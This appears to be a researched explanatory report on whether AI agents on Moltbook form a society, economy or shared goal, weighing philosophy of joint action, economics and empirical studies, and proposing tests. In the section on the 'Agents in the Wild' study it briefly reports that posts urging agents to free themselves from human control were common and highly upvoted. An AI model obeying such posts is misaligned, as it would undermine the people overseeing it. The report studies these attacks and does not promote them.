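# How to tell whether interacting AI agents form a society, an economy or a shared objective

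## What people mean when they say AI agents have formed a society

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and has tools. The model produces text, a program carries out any commands in the text, such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message, and the results go back to the model for its next step. This lets an agent work through many steps on a person's behalf, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. In 2026 people brought large numbers of these agents into contact with one another, and some observers described them in terms usually used for human beings, saying that they had formed a society, ran an economy or pursued a common aim.

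A language model on its own retains nothing from one session to the next. It works from the text in front of it, called its context, which has a maximum length. Agents get round these limits by keeping notes in files. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that runs on its user's own computer, stores its notes as plain text and consults them as it works, as Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* explains. But when a session outgrows the context, the software compresses the older part and loses some details. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, describes a popular post by an agent that had registered a second account because it had forgotten the first.

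Agents often interact because one operator connects them, gives each a role and passes the output of one to the next. Researchers have also put agents together to see what happens. In 2023 a group from Stanford and Google placed 25 of them in a virtual small town, Smallville, and asked them to play its inhabitants. A new kind of public place appeared in 2026, where agents belonging to thousands of different owners could meet without assigned roles.

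### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened that place, Moltbook, on 28 January 2026. It is a forum modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topical communities called submolts. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to write. Schlicht coded the site with his own OpenClaw agent. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) quotes him as wanting a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

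Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner sends it a link to an instruction file, which contains commands for downloading further files, registering an account, reading, posting, commenting and founding communities. The agent sends its owner a link for claiming the account, and the owner posts on X to prove ownership. The agent's list of periodic tasks also gains an instruction to fetch a certain page from Moltbook's server and do what it says if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. An agent can therefore keep posting for weeks without a human command for each post, and every agent on this schedule starts its visit from the same page of instructions.

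Owners vary in how much they contribute beyond this. Alexander supposes that some tell the agent "Post about whatever you want", some suggest a topic, and some supply text that the agent posts word for word.

Within days Moltbook had a religion, Crustafarianism. One user claimed that an agent had founded the religion's community "while I slept". Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* lists its five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell is mutable, serve without subservience, the heartbeat is prayer, context is consciousness. Three of these name parts of the software. For example, "heartbeat" is OpenClaw's term for the scheduled check-in. Another agent founded the Claw Republic, the self-described "first government & society of molts", and wrote it a manifesto. For signs of an economy, Platformer pointed to agents that swapped instructions, proposed collaborations and negotiated the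 purchase of a car. This seems to be the car purchase Willison mentions, in which an agent bargained with several dealers by email, so in that case no agent on Moltbook sold anything to another.

Moltbook's counter showed 32,912 agents on 30 January and more than 1.6 million by 5 February, but security researchers inspecting the database found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. In March, Meta bought the platform for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research division, as Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports.

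Moltbook had changed by autumn 2026, and if its religion and republic were institutions, they soon lost their influence. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) analysed 24,538 posts from the launch to 1 October, when the site claimed 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts between June and September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase. References to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% of posts to 0.7%, and terms related to consciousness from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about building and running agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The site offered more than 33,000 communities, but 80% of the recent posts were in one, "general". The recommended check-in is now every 30 minutes, and owners can still set an agent's aims and subjects.

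### The dispute of early 2026

The best-known enthusiastic claim came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of Moltbook that people's agents were "self-organizing on a Reddit-like site for AIs". Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Moltbook the first agent ecology that "combines scale with the messiness of the real world". Karpathy soon backed off and called the platform a "dumpster fire", and the screenshots that had impressed him turned out to be fake.

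The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that for many questions it does not matter whether AIs really have wants and goals, because they act as if they do, and that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network". The argument has some force where only the output counts, since a swindle can succeed whether or not the agent behind it wants anything. But it does not show that the agents form a network. If a thousand copies of one model would each write about consciousness when left alone, cutting every connection between them would not change what they wrote, and "network" would describe the website rather than the agents. Such a case is plausible, because Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of Moltbook's agents, has a documented tendency to drift towards such subjects when two copies of it talk to each other.

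Lin and colleagues also took the hopeful side. They examined more than 150,000 agents on Moltbook and, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), concluded that autonomous systems form thematic communities without human intervention. Their evidence was that the communities cluster by meaning, some around human interests such as travel and finance, others around consciousness or identity. But similar texts cluster whether or not their writers have ever met. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls Moltbook an "agent-only society", apparently meaning little more than a large, lasting population of agents with no people in the conversation.

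One objection from sceptics was that the bots on Moltbook were talking past each other. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the site "normal and imitative and performative", and relayed an observation that a third of the messages were duplicates. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School noted that the training data contains both Reddit and a great deal of science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on Moltbook, he said, "will post something that looks very much like a Reddit comment". *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports an analysis by Jing Wang, who found "profound individual inertia", meaning that an agent's initial prompt and underlying model drive what it does, and other agents' responses hardly alter it.

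The other objection was that people were writing or directing the bots' posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the content was a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by humans. Either objection could hold without the other, because agents may ignore one another even when nobody directs them, and may respond to each other a good deal when people direct them closely.

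In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander placed Moltbook somewhere between an imitation of a social network and a real one, and called it "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". His one piece of first-hand evidence was that when he asked his copy of Claude to take part, its comments resembled all the others. That counts against the idea that people typed most of the site by hand. It also counts about equally against the idea that the agents had developed a culture, since a newcomer with no history there could immediately write like the rest.

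### One study for both readings

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that both camps could use. It draws on a public archive that another group collected by observing the site without taking part. The archive covers the nine days from 28 January to 5 February 2026 and includes 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments and 3,790 communities. The paper's first main conclusion is that agents "spontaneously" develop governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. The second is that attacks that work by persuasion, typically posts urging agents to free themselves from human control, do far better than technical ones, and that posts containing attacks score six times as high as ordinary posts. The third is that the interaction beneath all this is "structurally hollow".

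Zhang and colleagues inferred an economy from keyword counts. They defined ten social categories and searched every post and comment for words belonging to each. Economy had 99,379 mentions and governance 99,952, more than cooperation, conflict or emotional support. They identified three phases in the daily counts: "tribal bonding" on days 1 and 2, "institution building" on days 3 and 4, and a "stable society" from day 5, in which economy accounted for 37% and governance for 33%. The data for this last phase cover at most five days.

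A keyword count measures only what agents say. An agent that offers to sell something, an agent that writes about markets and an agent that advertises a worthless token all add to the total. Such totals can also be misleading. The study's separate count of cryptocurrency terms matched 55.5% of posts, but the list included "MOLT", which is part of the platform's own name and appeared in 44,094 posts. The clearest financial activity in the data was the minting of a token called CLAW, for which 136 agent names posted an identical line of code 2,411 times. Zhang and colleagues report no completed trade between agents, and no price that moved with supply or demand. On religion, they themselves ask whether the agents coordinate around shared beliefs or merely reproduce patterns from their training data.

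For the interaction they left the words aside and looked at who answered whom. They drew an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post or comment that it answered, then asked how many arrows had a partner running the other way. There were 3,083 pairs of agents with arrows in both directions and 142,899 pairs with an arrow in one direction only. A mutual pair contributes two arrows, so the share of arrows that found an answer is

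2 × 3,083 / (2 × 3,083 + 142,899) ≈ 4.1%.

They report this figure as reciprocity and describe it as a share of pairs, but the share of pairs would be 3,083 out of 145,982, or about 2%.

The other structural evidence supports the same conclusion. Direct replies to posts made up 88.8% of comments, and only 0.09% of comments were two or more levels down in a thread. No thread went deeper than four levels, while Reddit discussions often pass ten. More than half of the posts (55.1%) received no comments. De Mooy repeats a figure of 93% for posts without a response, so the two counts must differ in their data or definitions. Just over half of the comments were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Nearly half of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

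The 4.1% reciprocity is low, but Zhang and colleagues give no human figure computed in the same way, so the reader cannot tell how low. The average also mixes very different accounts. In their table, the ten most active agents wrote 164,648 comments, which works out to 48% of the total. The busiest, WinWard, wrote 31,740 comments and 79 posts. An account like this can comment on thousands of agents that will never answer, which lowers the reciprocity of the whole site. A small group of agents could have real conversations with almost no effect on the average, so the average cannot rule out such a group, though nobody has shown that one existed.

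Zhang and colleagues' data only partly support their abstract's claim that the agents that discuss consciousness most "interact least". The researchers sorted agents into four groups by how much identity language they used. The top group had 22.1 partners on average, 38% fewer than the 35.4 of the group below it. But the bottom group, which hardly used such language, had the fewest, at 18.0.

The study's stated limitations are that keywords may over- or undercount, that nine days is short, and that the findings are correlations from a single platform. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) later found much the same combination on a larger scale. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, they analysed over 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents and found many statistical regularities of human online communities, such as a few accounts producing most of the activity. Unlike in human communities,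 however, upvotes grow less than proportionally with the size of the discussion.

The two readings can both be true, because the claim that a society formed in three to five days is about what the agents wrote, while the claim that it was hollow is about whether they answered one another.

### Resemblance and two kinds of coordination

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, society, for three situations.

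*Resemblance* means that the agents' output looks like the product of a society, an economy or a common plan, whatever caused it. When rain starts, everyone in a street opens an umbrella within a few seconds. They are all responding to the rain and not to each other, though from above it might look like a drill. The rain is a common cause, which means it makes them behave alike without any influence between them. Agents can also behave alike because they share a model, have the same instruction page or were trained on the same science fiction.

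*Designed coordination* means that agents fit their actions together because a person or a program has assigned the roles and rules. In a restaurant kitchen, the head chef puts one cook on sauces and another on fish. The cooks depend on each other, but the chef decides how their work fits together. A company does the same when it has one agent write code and another test it. The 136 names that minted CLAW are probably another example, with a single operator directing them.

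*Autonomous coordination* means that agents fit their actions together by influencing one another, without a person directing them. For example, people walking in opposite directions on a crowded pavement form streams because each steps in behind someone who is already getting through. No one plans the streams, and they break up if the walkers stop reacting to each other.

Resemblance is what an observer sees first, and it can come from designed coordination, autonomous coordination, both or neither. Schlicht designed the forum and the schedule of visits, but the agents may or may not have influenced one another once there. The figures in *Agents in the Wild* leave little doubt about the resemblance, and they give some evidence of designed coordination but very little of autonomous coordination. A more promising candidate for autonomous coordination is the message board on which about 1,200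 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026.

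## Turning the claim into properties that can be observed

The claim "the agents formed a society" is hard to refute because almost anything that agents post can pass for a sign of it. To test the claim, one has to replace it with statements that could turn out false. One such statement is that agents who join a community with a rule against advertising will advertise less there than the same agents do elsewhere. Another is that when one agent drops out of a task, the others will take over its part. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked for decades on what it takes to act together, and social scientists on what makes a norm, an institution or a market. A tester can draw most of the necessary statements from their definitions.

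### A shared objective

A shared objective requires more than autonomous coordination. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two strangers walking alongside each other can avoid colliding and respond to each other in complex ways, yet not be walking together.

In a 1992 paper on "shared cooperative activity", the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman proposed what the extra element might be. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features: the participants respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting one another in it. Their detailed plans must also mesh. Two people who both intend to paint a house together do not yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple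 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Shared Agency*). Participants' reasons can differ, however. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

Bratman's 2022 version has five conditions, which he illustrates with two people who mean to travel to Boston together:

- Each intends that they travel together.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of the car.
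- Each intends that their plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each one's intention lasts, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

He offers these conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary, so agents that fail one of them might still be acting together. For an observer, the most useful consequence is that agents who intend to act together have a reason to help each other. If one traveller knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, the intention to travel together gives her a reason to carry it, which she would not have if they merely happened to be on the same flight. An observer can test for this in AI agents by giving one agent a difficulty that affects only its own part of the work and seeing whether the others help.

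Computer scientists needed a definition they could build into software. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow the same signs, but nobody would call them a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes the convoy in detail. Driver A leads the way until driver B recognises the route home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. This arrangement is fragile. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, nothing in it stops him from speeding away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Each driver can misread the other even when both are considerate and nothing goes wrong.

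Their remedy is the *joint persistent goal*. Let p be the outcome the team wants and q its reason for wanting it. The definition uses mutual belief, which means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. In a slightly simplified notation:

JPG(p, q) = MB(not p) and MG(p) and [WMG(p) until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)].

MB stands for mutual belief and MG for mutual goal. In words, the members mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they all want it to become true. WMG(p) means that they mutually believe that each holds p as a *weak goal*, and this mutual belief must last until they agree that p is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. A member holds p as a weak goal if it is still trying to bring p about, or if it has privately discovered that p is achieved or hopeless and is trying to let the others know.

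The theory includes the weak goal because members can learn different things at different times. An agent that finds the goal hopeless has to drop it, which ends the joint commitment, but the duty to tell the partners remains until they know. The theory therefore predicts that members will send messages at particular moments, above all when one learns something that makes the others' work pointless. A tester can check this by giving one agent proof that the task is finished and watching whether it informs those still working. Levesque and colleagues assume that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually. Real agents lose messages and run out of context, so one failure to pass on the news does not prove that the agents had no common goal.

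Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulated helicopter pilots that had only pre-planned, hand-coded coordination. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone. Another pilot shot down the obstacle in the company's path but did not mention it, so the company planned a needless detour. These pilots looked like a team while things went to plan. Agents with fixed roles and agents with a common aim can behave identically until something unexpected happens, which is a reason to test for a shared goal by introducing unexpected events.

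Bratman and the computer scientists also predict different behavior when a partner goes quiet. For Bratman, each agent's intention depends on the other's continuing, so an agent that finds its partner gone has, other things equal, a reason to stop. Under a joint persistent goal, an agent that only suspects its partner has given up must keep working until the status of the goal is common knowledge. The two accounts differ less if the agent first asks its silent partner what has happened, so asking is a better sign of a shared goal than stopping or carrying on.

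For Gilbert, the essential element is what the participants owe one another. On her account, people who walk together have made a *joint commitment*, which forms when each openly expresses readiness and which nobody can cancel alone. If Jack walks so fast that Sue cannot keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, people can make such a commitment simply by one asking "Want to X?" and the other answering "Sure". Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* treats the obligation as a criterion that any account based on individuals' intentions, such as Bratman's, has trouble meeting.

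Bratman replies that the members of a string quartet can play together even if they insist that they owe one another nothing. He also argues that two people who plunder a village together can have no duty to do their shares, since the plunder is immoral. Gilbert answers that they do have such a duty, but of a special, non-moral kind. An observer can use her idea without settling this dispute, by checking logs for requests for release, objections to unannounced departures and rebukes of slackers. But a language model can easily write a rebuke because it was trained on many human examples. A rebuke is better evidence if the agent that receives it then changes its conduct, or if the others treat that agent differently when it does not.

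### A society

A society doesn't need a common aim, since people with opposed aims live under the same rules. The claim that agents have formed a society is mainly about the rules they share and why they follow them.

The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), analysed institutions as rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper counts as money because people treat it as money. Scott Alexander's second post on Moltbook, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), reports that an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king of the site and received 316,416 upvotes. Alexander attributes the total to an exploit its owner had found. Even if the votes were genuine, Shellraiser would be a king in Searle's sense only if other agents treated its word differently from anyone else's, for instance by following its orders or asking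 its permission.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of expectations in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Roughly, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it on condition that they expect others to follow it and think that others expect the same of them. Opening an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm in this sense, because people would do it even if nobody else did. To test whether a rule is a norm for an agent, we can show the agent evidence that the others have stopped following it. If the agent's conduct stays the same, the rule was not a norm for that agent, which may have followed it simply because it was in the prompt.

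The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users governed them without a state or a private owner. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the long-lived ones typically had clear limits on who could take how much, members who kept watch, and penalties that grew with repeated offences. She also distinguished the rules people use from those that exist only on paper. The manifesto of Moltbook's Claw Republic was a set of rules on paper. To count the Claw Republic as a government, we would need a case in which an agent did something only because the manifesto required it.

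These accounts concern rules that persist while members come and go. A society therefore also needs shared memory, meaning a record or convention that outlasts the agents who made it and changes what later agents do. Moltbook's agents struck Alexander as "much better at founding things than continuing them". Most projects gained no support beyond their founder, and a few drew one or two agents who wrote that they would help but did nothing lasting.

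### An economy

An economy needs at least a scarce resource, agents that control it, and exchange on terms both sides accept. The economic historian Douglass North argued in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) that exchange is costly even when both sides want it, because each has to find out what it is getting and needs some reason to believe the other will deliver. Institutions, which he described as the rules of the game, lower these costs.

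The scarcity requirement alone excludes much of what observers took for trade on Moltbook. An agent that shares a file of instructions still has the file, so swapping such files is closer to conversation than to trade. Computing time, money and access to an account are scarce, because one agent's use of them leaves less for another.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines its version of an economy, the "sandbox economy", as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. One of its imagined examples contains every element of the minimum. Two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment in virtual currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. There is one room, each assistant can insist or yield, and they agree on a price.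 The payment has value for the assistant that receives it because other agents will accept it.

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by how freely they interact with the human economy. They point out that an unplanned and completely open agent economy would in practice be the same as agents taking part in the existing human one. The popular claim can therefore mean either that agents take part in the human economy, as an agent does when it haggles with car dealers by email, or that they have an economy of their own. Showing the second requires evidence of exchange between agents.

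Alexander found little of this in Moltbook's first days. One group of agents tried to open a market where people would do small jobs for agents, such as solving CAPTCHAs, but neither people nor agents joined. Another agent offered a dollar's worth of cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed a product and posted about it, and at least one seems to have collected. Alexander said this was "sort of" the first time he had seen AIs use cryptocurrency among themselves.

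An economy also differs from a shared objective. Searle imagined a class of business school graduates who all believe Adam Smith's claim that selfish trade benefits everyone. Each sets out to get rich and, in doing so, to help humanity. They all have the same aim and know that they do, but they are not acting together. Active trade among AI agents therefore would not show whether they were pursuing a common plan.

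### Whether inner states matter

Much of the philosophy above defines acting together by what goes on in the participants' minds. Searle argues for this by imagining people scattered about a park who run to a central shelter when it begins to rain, and then the same people making the same movements as dancers in a performance. Only the dancers act together, although a film of the two events would show no difference. Searle concluded that the difference is internal, and that each dancer has an intention about what "we" are doing that does not reduce to individual intentions. If he is right, we could not establish that agents share an objective from a log of their actions and messages alone.

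Others look only at function. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we take the *intentional stance* towards a thing when we predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. On his view, if such predictions keep succeeding where simpler ones fail, nothing more is needed for the thing to have beliefs and desires. Philip Pettit applies a similar standard to groups. He is willing to call a group an intentional subject if it generally acts sensibly given its goals and the evidence it has.

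Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, separate what acting jointly is from what causes it. Their account builds on the idea of a *collective goal*, an outcome to which several actions are directed together. Something must coordinate the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about, such as an intention, a habit, a biological function or some feature of the situation. Leaves that block a drain together, when no single leaf blocks it, produce only a collective outcome because nothing coordinates them in this way. Long before biologists knew much about the mechanism, they had learned that ants work to protect and feed the fungus they grow. The same approach suits AI agents, whose inner workings are also poorly understood. However, the definition is broad enough to include coordination by a schedule that a programmer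 wrote, so finding a collective goal does not show whether the coordination was designed.

Alexander's version of the functional view is the easiest to apply to posts. He sets aside whether agents are conscious and asks whether what they write has *real causes* and *real effects*. Suppose an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency website. The post has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and complains more when the code has more bugs. It has a real effect if the agent, offered a choice the next day between a cryptocurrency site and an online shop, tends to avoid the cryptocurrency site. Similarly, a religion that forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath has a real effect if its members' owners find their projects held up one day a week. Alexander compares this to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he raises a horde and overthrows the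 mayor, at which point it no longer matters that he was playing.

Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" by this standard. One agent thanked another for a workflow that it said had ended its weeks of debate about software design, but no agent can think about such things for weeks, so the post had no real cause. A possible exception was the agent Eudaemon_0, which picked up an Islamic concept of sincerity from another agent and kept using it in its own posts. Alexander suspected that a messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's owner kept the concept permanently in the agent's prompt. If so, one agent did influence another, but through an app that a person had made.

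The functional approach still has to check who was in control, because agents can produce real effects that someone else is responsible for. For example, one person might direct a spam campaign through a thousand agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we similarly lose our reason to credit a subject with a mind if someone else's attitudes entirely explain its behaviour.

The same issue arises for the stronger claim that a group has a mind of its own. Pettit's best argument for this claim is a puzzle about voting. Three colleagues will take the train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on only one count, and no two object to the same one. If they vote directly on whether to take the train, all three vote no. But if they vote on each count separately, every count passes by two to one, and the group concludes that it should take the train,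 though none of its members thinks so. Critics reply that the members' own determination to keep the group consistent may explain this. With AI agents, a short program that tallies the votes would produce the same result, so such a verdict is weak evidence of a group mind unless the agents chose the procedure themselves.

In practice, the two sides can agree on many tests. The picnickers and the dancers make the same movements only as long as nothing changes. If the rain stops halfway, the picnickers slow down and the dancers keep running, and if a dancer falls, the others may rearrange themselves around her. Someone who believes in intentions can treat these different reactions as evidence of different intentions, while Dennett's side can treat them as most of what having an intention is. Bratman is close to the functional side here, since he defines a shared intention partly by its function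 and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve that function.

Both sides should therefore accept a test that disturbs the agents and records who helps, who informs the others and who adjusts. Neither should give much weight to an agent's statement that it shares a goal, since the model can write that whether or not it is true. They would disagree about how to interpret evidence from inside the model. If researchers found a representation of "our task" in each agent's internal activity, Searle's side would consider it directly relevant to whether the agents share a goal, while Butterfill and Sinigaglia could treat it as a discovery about the mechanism. Searle would still be hard to satisfy, because on his view a person can have a "we" intention even while hallucinating the other participants.

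### Which claim needs which property

The table combines these accounts into one list of requirements for testing. None of the philosophers or economists above proposed this combined list. "Required" means the claim fails without the property. "Supporting" means the property makes the claim more likely, but the claim can hold without it.

| Property | Shared objective | Society | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
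| Autonomy | Required: agents must choose their own steps, though a person may have set the goal | Required: otherwise the customs belong to the people giving the orders | Required: an agent must be able to refuse a deal, even if it trades for an owner |
| Mutual influence | Required: each must adjust to what the others do | Required: members follow a norm partly because others do | Required: one side's offer must affect what the other does |
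| Shared goal | Required: it is what the claim asserts | Not needed: rivals can live under the same rules | Not needed: buyer and seller want different things |
| Shared memory | Supporting: long tasks need records, short ones may not | Required: an institution has to outlast its founders | Supporting: credit and reputation need it, an immediate swap does not |
| Negotiation over resources | Supporting: it can reconcile plans that clash, but plans may fit from the start | Not needed: customs can spread by imitation | Required: both sides must accept terms for something scarce, if only by taking a fixed offer |
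| Prices | Not needed: a team can divide work without them | Not needed: duties and gifts can do the same job | Supporting: barter works without a common price |
| Commitments | Supporting: Gilbert requires an undertaking, Bratman only intentions that last | Supporting: kept promises suggest a norm, but norms also bind those who promised nothing | Supporting: they matter when one side delivers later |
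| Enforcement | Not needed: partners may cooperate because they want the result | Supporting: some norms hold because everyone expects them to | Supporting: software can secure property without punishing anyone |

The most disputable entry in the table is the one on commitments for a shared objective. Followers of Gilbert would mark it "required", and so would anyone who thinks a persisting joint goal is itself a commitment. In the table, a commitment means an undertaking, such as a promise, and Bratman's travellers can share an objective without making one.

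The columns show why the absence of prices or contracts refutes so little, since a group can coordinate through a common goal or a shared record instead. But if the agents don't influence one another, all three claims fail.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for any of these properties comes in three grades. The weakest is a pattern that the property would produce. The next is a pattern stronger than in a *null model*, a calculation or control run that shows what the data would look like without the property. The strongest comes from an *intervention*, in which someone deliberately changes one part of the system and the pattern changes in the way they had predicted from the claim. Most of the evidence for a society on Moltbook, including the keyword counts and the communities that clustered by topic, is of the weakest grade.

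One possible claim is that the agents have a currency, meaning something that sellers accept because they expect others to accept it from them. Agents might be observed creating tokens, talking about them and sending them to one another. Moltbook had much of this, including the mass minting of the CLAW token. Shellraiser also had a coin, with a displayed market value of $4.35 million, a figure that Astral Codex Ten assumed was fake. Neither case shows an agent accepting a token as payment. The one-dollar bounty does show this, but the cryptocurrency used already had value among people, so the payment suggests only that agents can use human money.

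For the next grade, suppose that agents made 1,000 token transfers in a week, and that in 240 cases the receiver did a job for the sender within an hour. (These numbers, and those below, are made up.) Busy agents would produce some of these matches by chance. We can estimate how many by keeping all the jobs and all the transfers between each pair of agents, but moving each transfer to a random time when its sender was active. If 1,000 reshuffles give 90 matches on average and never more than 130, then transfers and jobs coincide more often than chance would explain. This doesn't establish that the tokens are a currency, because the result would be the same if a shared instruction page told every agent to thank anyone who helped it by sending a token.

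An experiment can help tell whether a token is a currency or only a way of saying thank you, because only a currency depends on what the receiver can do with it next. The experimenter runs a few popular shops in each of 40 communities and, in a random half of the communities, has those shops stop taking the token. Agents should discover this by trying to spend it. They should not be told to refuse the token, since language models tend to follow instructions and might refuse it for that reason alone. If the token is a currency, other agents in those 20 communities should begin to refuse it or ask for more of it. Acceptance might fall from, say, 80% to 30% there while staying near 80% in the other communities. If the token is only a way of saying thank you, agents should go on accepting it after the shops have stopped.

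## Checking that the agents, and not people, produced the behaviour

If people produced the behaviour, all three claims fail, so this check comes first. A tester has to find out who set the goal, who wrote the prompt, what triggered each action and who controls the accounts. The text of a post is rarely enough to tell, because the same post announcing a new religion could come from an agent running on a timer, an agent following its owner's instructions, or the owner writing it without an agent.

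### Tracing the operator

The best evidence is the agent's log, which records whether a timer, another agent's message or the owner started each run. The files the agent loads at the start of a run are the next best. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how Moltbook owners use these files to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners probably do this in detail and others loosely. Agents can also edit the files themselves (*Autoreflection*, 2026), so a tester needs each file's history as well as its current text.

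Researchers studying Moltbook from outside lacked the records that a company running its own agents can keep. They mostly had public posts, profiles and timestamps, and could not be sure that an agent had written a given post. Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a 404 Media investigation which found that, for a time, anyone could post as any agent without the key because the site's database was exposed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook does not restrict human participation, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether every account was non-human.

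Finding out who runs several accounts is just as hard. The obvious method is to group agents by the X account that claimed them. *MoltGraph* (2026) did this and found 2,328 agents under the handle of Moltbook's creator, who had made many of them for maintenance and testing. The next largest handle had only four, which is too low to be the real maximum if only about 17,000 people owned all the site's agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that owners do not have to link themselves to their agents, which may partly explain the low count. A person can also open several X accounts, and 31% of the owner accounts that Li examined had no followers.

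Similar names can also suggest that one operator created many agents. In an early sample of 22,020 agents, Li found 6,823 whose names differed from at least two others only by a number or a common suffix. One operator probably created the 167 variants of "coalition_node", but the 125 variants of "Gpt" could easily have come from many operators.

### The rhythm of posting

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to use timestamps to get around these problems. An agent that follows Moltbook's schedule becomes active about every four hours, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make the intervals uneven.

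The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Here are two made-up accounts with five posts each. The first has gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. Their mean is 4.0, they differ from it by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.02. Dividing by the number of gaps and taking the square root gives the standard deviation:

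√(0.02 / 4) ≈ 0.07, and 0.07 / 4.0 ≈ 0.02.

The second account has gaps of 0.2, 9.0, 1.0 and 5.8 hours. The mean is again 4.0, but the differences are −3.8, 5.0, −3.0 and 1.8, and their squares add up to 51.68:

√(51.68 / 4) ≈ 3.6, and 3.6 / 4.0 ≈ 0.9.

Li classifies an account as autonomous below 0.5, ambiguous between 0.5 and 1.0, and human-influenced above 1.0. By this rule, the first account is clearly autonomous and the second is ambiguous. With so few gaps, though, the second account's label depends on how the figure is calculated. Many statistical programs divide by one less than the number of gaps, which would raise the figure to 1.04 and change the label to human-influenced.

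The final version of the study covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a classification, and the other 46,094 (82%) had too few. Of the 9,838, the study classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. Accounts classified as autonomous therefore made up 2.7% of all accounts, and those classified as human-influenced made up 9.6%.

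A more basic weakness is that the method makes an agent look less autonomous the more selective it is about posting. A regular schedule produces regular posts only if the agent posts nearly every time it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random fraction p of its visits. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p), which is about 0.7 if it posts on half its visits and about 0.95 if it posts on a tenth of them. To score below 0.5, the agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

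*Autoreflection* lists other ways an agent's timing can become irregular without a person directing it. Another agent may mention it and wake it early, the site may make it wait and retry, or its owner's laptop may be off. In *Form Without Function*, University of Passau researchers applied a similar classification to the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their data and found 99 of them irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person typing. These figures show that automated activity can be very irregular, but not that Li mislabelled these accounts, because they include comments, which Li's final version leaves out.

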